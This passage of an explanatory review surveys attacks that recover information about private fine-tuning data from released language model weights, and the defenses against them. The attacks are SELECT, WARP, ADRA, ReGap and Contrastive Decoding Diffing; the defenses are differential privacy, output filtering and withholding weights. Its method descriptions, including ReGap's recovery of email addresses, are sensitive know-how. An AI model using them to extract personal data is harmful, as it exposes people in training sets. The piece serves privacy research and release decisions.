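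The experiments are small compared with the releases that motivate the paper. The largest model has 3 billion parameters, no text is longer than 64 tokens, and each final model went through one stage of fine-tuning on one kind of text. The introduction describes the method as practical for millions of documents, but the largest seed corpus tested has about 100,000. (For the comparison of seed corpora, the text gives the size as 10,000 documents and the table's caption gives it as 100,000.) The introduction also mentions an analysis in which a larger seed corpus brings SELECT closer to the true data than the baselines. The results don't include this test, only one that varies the share of true training texts in the corpus.

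Later work has not yet supplied the missing large-scale tests. In *WARP*, published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues estimate the proportions of different categories in a model's fine-tuning data from the base and final weights. They tested only BERT and GPT-2 small, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, and their best average error was more than twice as large on GPT-2 small (0.104) as on BERT (0.046). They leave open whether averaging the base and final models still gives useful checkpoints when developers train a model in several stages with different objectives, as they usually do with large language models.

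## What the work implies for releasing models trained on private data

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patients' letters and then releases the weights. It could give away five different things:

- substitute data, meaning public text that would train a similar model
- the subject or mixture of the letters, for example that a third of them concern diabetes
- whether a particular letter, which the attacker already has, was in the training data
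- facts about the patients, such as a named person's address
- the wording of the letters

SELECT produces only substitute data, so it can't return an unpublished letter. That makes it a small threat to the patients, though possibly a larger one to a company that paid a lot for its training data. But the attacker can already run the final model, so substitute data is mainly useful for training a different model, such as a larger one. Morris and colleagues retrained only the same base models, so it is unclear how well the chosen texts would work for others.

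### When the private text is in the seed corpus

Morris and colleagues also tested what happens if the private data has leaked onto the web. They put the true training texts into the seed corpus and cut the number of other texts from 90,000 to 1,000, which raised the true texts' share from 10% to about 90%. As that share rose, the retrained model became more accurate and the selected data moved closer to the true data. The researchers take this as a sign that an attacker may be able to "locate" true fine-tuning data inside a public dataset.

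The rise alone doesn't show that SELECT finds the true texts, because random selection should have improved too. A random pick of 1,000 texts would contain about 100 true ones at the start of the test and about 900 at the end. The paper describes no random baseline for this test and doesn't report how many of the selected texts were true. If SELECT had picked 300 true texts when chance would give 100, that would be good evidence that it finds them. Someone else's reworded copy of Morris's thread announcing the paper includes the claim that SELECT tends to favor the original data when some of it is available, but it gives no count either.

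### The authors' advice

The paper's ethics section is mostly about companies. It links recovering training data to protecting their intellectual property, and it advises them to approach open-weight releases "with caution". It doesn't discuss the people whose details might be in the data. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Information Theory for Language Models* (2025), Morris described a similar use: trying to recreate a competitor's dataset when the competitor has released both a base model and a fine-tuned one. He would scale the search up to trillions of tokens for this.

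On the same podcast, Morris guessed that the developers of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had neither anonymized its training data nor used privacy-preserving training. Morris added that the developers more or less know outsiders lack the right tools to "decrypt" the weights. In the copy of the thread, Morris is convinced that weights hold far more information than anyone can currently extract. This is a researcher's expectation, and SELECT's results don't establish it. But it matters for a release decision because a company can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so an attack invented in 2030 could be used on a model released today.

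### Subject and mixture

The subject of the training data is fairly easy to find. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small model, two on each of 18 public datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. A simple classifier trained on the adapters for 17 datasets then predicted the subject of the remaining one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 42% of the time using statistics about the weights, 61% using the model's internal activations and 64% using the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."

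The result from the weights is not firmly above chance, since its 95% interval runs from 19% to 64% when Rane allows for the two adapters per dataset being related. The weights still reveal at least as much as the model's answers, because anyone with the weights can generate the answers. Rane's statistics recorded the size of the weight changes but not their direction, which SELECT uses. For a company, the 64% result from generated text matters more, because offering the model through a paid service would not have hidden the subject.

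The subject of a private dataset is often known, but the proportions within the data may be confidential. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, studied properties such as patient demographics and how common a disease is among the patients. They attacked models fine-tuned on ChatDoctor, a medical dataset, in two ways. One attack prompts the model to generate text. The other uses "shadow models", which the attacker trains on data with known properties, to connect word frequencies with the property. They report that the attacks succeeded on several pretrained models. Removing names from the data wouldn't prevent this, because the proportions would stay the same.

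Another team, Huang and colleagues, gets such proportions with a method called WARP, which uses nearly the same gradient score as SELECT. The attacker collects labeled examples of each category and measures how strongly their gradients at each of 15 synthetic checkpoints point toward the final model. A small neural network then turns the average scores for each category into proportions. To train that network, the attacker has to fine-tune more models on known mixtures (32 in each of the team's tests).

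| Average error per category | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP | 0.046 | 0.104 |

An error of 0.046 means that if 30% of the private data was about sports, the estimate would typically be off by four or five percentage points. On GPT-2, WARP removed only about a third of the error that comes from assuming equal proportions. WARP was more accurate than membership inference on average, but on each model it was less accurate on two of the four datasets. The paper's text gives WARP's improvement over membership inference as 35% and 30%, but the figures in its table give 27% and 26%. WARP can only measure categories that the attacker has already thought of and has examples for.

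### Whether a known text was included

Three of the people behind SELECT worked on this question next. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called ADRA, which trains the released model further to bring out what it has memorized. The attacker splits each candidate text in two, gives the model the first part and has it write many continuations. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that resemble the real second part or one of several decoys taken from other candidates. The decoys are meant to limit how much the model can learn about the text from the attack itself. After this training, the attacker infers that the texts the model reconstructs best were in its original training data.

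The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives 50%. The results varied a lot:

| Test | ADRA (better version) | Sampling without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, hard version | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 3 fine-tuning data, Aya subset | 66.5% | 61.3% |
| Tulu 3 fine-tuning data, WildChat subset | 65.6% | 56.9% |
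| Competition mathematics problems | 85.9% | 72.7% |
| Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 90.4% |

The 98.4% result is less alarming than it looks because the model could have scored well just by picking up DeepSeek-R1's style, without remembering any particular answer. The team trained it only on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the outside texts were another model's answers to the same questions. The Tulu 3 results are closer to a real release because Tulu 3 is a published model with a large, varied fine-tuning set. An AUROC of 66% is better than guessing but far too low to establish whether one patient's letter was in the data.

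An attacker doesn't need the exact wording, though. ADRA scored 86.2% on the mathematics problems when the team paraphrased the candidates. Reproducing a text was still much harder. Even after ADRA's extra training, the model's continuations of the mathematics problems contained on average only about 12% of the short word sequences in the real text.

### Facts about people

A model can stop giving out a personal detail that is still stored in its weights. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails. After further training on Wikipedia text, the models gave the right address less often. The attacker in the study has only this later model, the names, and the knowledge that the answers are email addresses.

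The attack, ReGap, has the model guess addresses for a list of names, keeps the guesses the model assigns the highest probability, and trains a small adapter on them. Although many of these guesses may be wrong, the attack raised the share of real addresses the model gave correctly by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Email addresses often follow a pattern, so some of the recovered addresses could be good guesses. Li and colleagues checked by adding the same adapters to two matched models. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had seen the addresses and didn't improve in the one that hadn't, so earlier exposure mattered. But recovery was much weaker when the names and answers were paired at random, which suggests that ReGap would do better at recovering a work email address than a patient number. Recovery was also much weaker after unlearning,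 which is extra training meant to make a model forget specific data.

### Exact wording

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered specific details by running the base and final models side by side. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, starts with almost no prompt (just "The", for example) and chooses each next token by a score that favors whatever fine-tuning made more likely:

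score = 2 × log(probability under the final model) − log(probability under the base model)

Suppose the base and final models both give one token a probability of 0.4, while a second token's probability rises from 0.02 in the base model to 0.2 in the final model. Ordinary sampling from the final model would choose the first token twice as often as the second. The score divides the square of each token's final probability by its base probability, which gives 0.4 for the first token and 2 for the second, so the second becomes five times as likely as the first. Over hundreds of tokens, this steers the text toward the fine-tuning data.

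The team tested four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents about five subjects, including a fictional drug approval. An AI grader judged that the method recovered at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. The team calls this "verbatim" recovery, though the term refers to exact details rather than whole documents.

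The invented documents were also very repetitive. The AI model that wrote them included a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in 25% to 56% of the documents on four of the subjects, and the method recovered her name. A detail in half of the training documents is much easier to recover than one in a single patient's letter. The team also tried models fine-tuned on existing reasoning datasets and recovered their tasks, their formats and some made-up words from the examples, but left a systematic test on naturally occurring text to future work.

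### What a company can do before release

| Method | What it reveals | Base model needed? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Substitute data | Yes | A large body of public text |
| WARP | Proportions of known categories | Yes | Labeled examples of each category |
| Rane's classifier | Subject | Yes, to train the classifier | Other datasets on known subjects |
| ADRA | Whether a text was included | No | The candidate text |
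| ReGap | Facts about people | No | Names and the form of the answer |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Repeated details | Yes, for full strength | Output probabilities |

Withholding the base model would stop SELECT and WARP in their present form, but many companies fine-tune a base model that is already public. A company that withholds its own base model also has to be careful about releasing several fine-tuned versions of it. Rane cites earlier work that recovered a base model's weights from several of its LoRA fine-tunes.

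Withholding the base model would do less against the other attacks. On Tulu 3, a simple membership test that compares the final model's loss with the base model's scored 68.0% and 66.2% on the two subsets, and ADRA came within two points of that without the base model. Brzozowski and colleagues also tested their method without the base model's part. At the best settings they tested, the average grade out of 5 fell from 4.49 to 3.71 on a 1-billion-parameter model and from 4.36 to 3.13 on the 32-billion one. So an attacker with only the final model would still recover some details, though fewer.

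Removing duplicates should reduce memorization, because models memorize repeated text more readily. But deleting copies of a document would still leave many different documents that mention the same person, such as the Elena Rodriguez documents. Removing names and addresses protects people more directly, but not completely. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites attacks that used the surrounding text to work out the removed details with high accuracy. Neither measure hides what the data is about or prevents someone from finding substitute data.

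Differential privacy is the only one of these measures with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible final models, the training must satisfy

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, an attacker who starts 50% sure that a letter was in the data can end up at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, the limit is above 99.9%. The guarantee covers anything anyone later does with the weights, including ADRA, ReGap and attacks not yet invented.

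However, the guarantee protects individual records, and a patient may have many. If the hospital holds 20 letters about one person and trains with ε = 1 per letter, the bound for that person weakens to ε = 20, unless the developer counts all of a patient's letters as one record. Differential privacy also isn't meant to hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as how common a disease is. SELECT would probably still find substitute data, as long as the model was accurate enough to give useful pseudo-labels. Segal and colleagues add that the noise often makes a fine-tuned language model noticeably worse or more expensive to train.

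Their own defense avoids that drawback by changing the model's output probabilities as it generates text. It keeps the fine-tuned model's preferences for a few tokens, 20 out of 32,000 in their tests, and resets the rest to match the base model. They report strong protection against extraction with no visible loss of quality. But the defense only works if the company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads the weights can skip this step. Running the model as a service would also block ADRA and ReGap, unless customers can fine-tune it, and would block Contrastive Decoding Diffing if the service doesn't reveal probabilities. These protections are a strong reason not to release the weights of a model trained on sensitive data about individuals, unless the developer trained it with a small ε.

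In the European Union, the answer also affects whether data protection law applies to the model itself. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In July 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance on how developers can assess their own models, including by attacking them. Under the Board's test, SELECT's public texts would not by themselves make a model personal data, but email addresses recovered with ReGap could.
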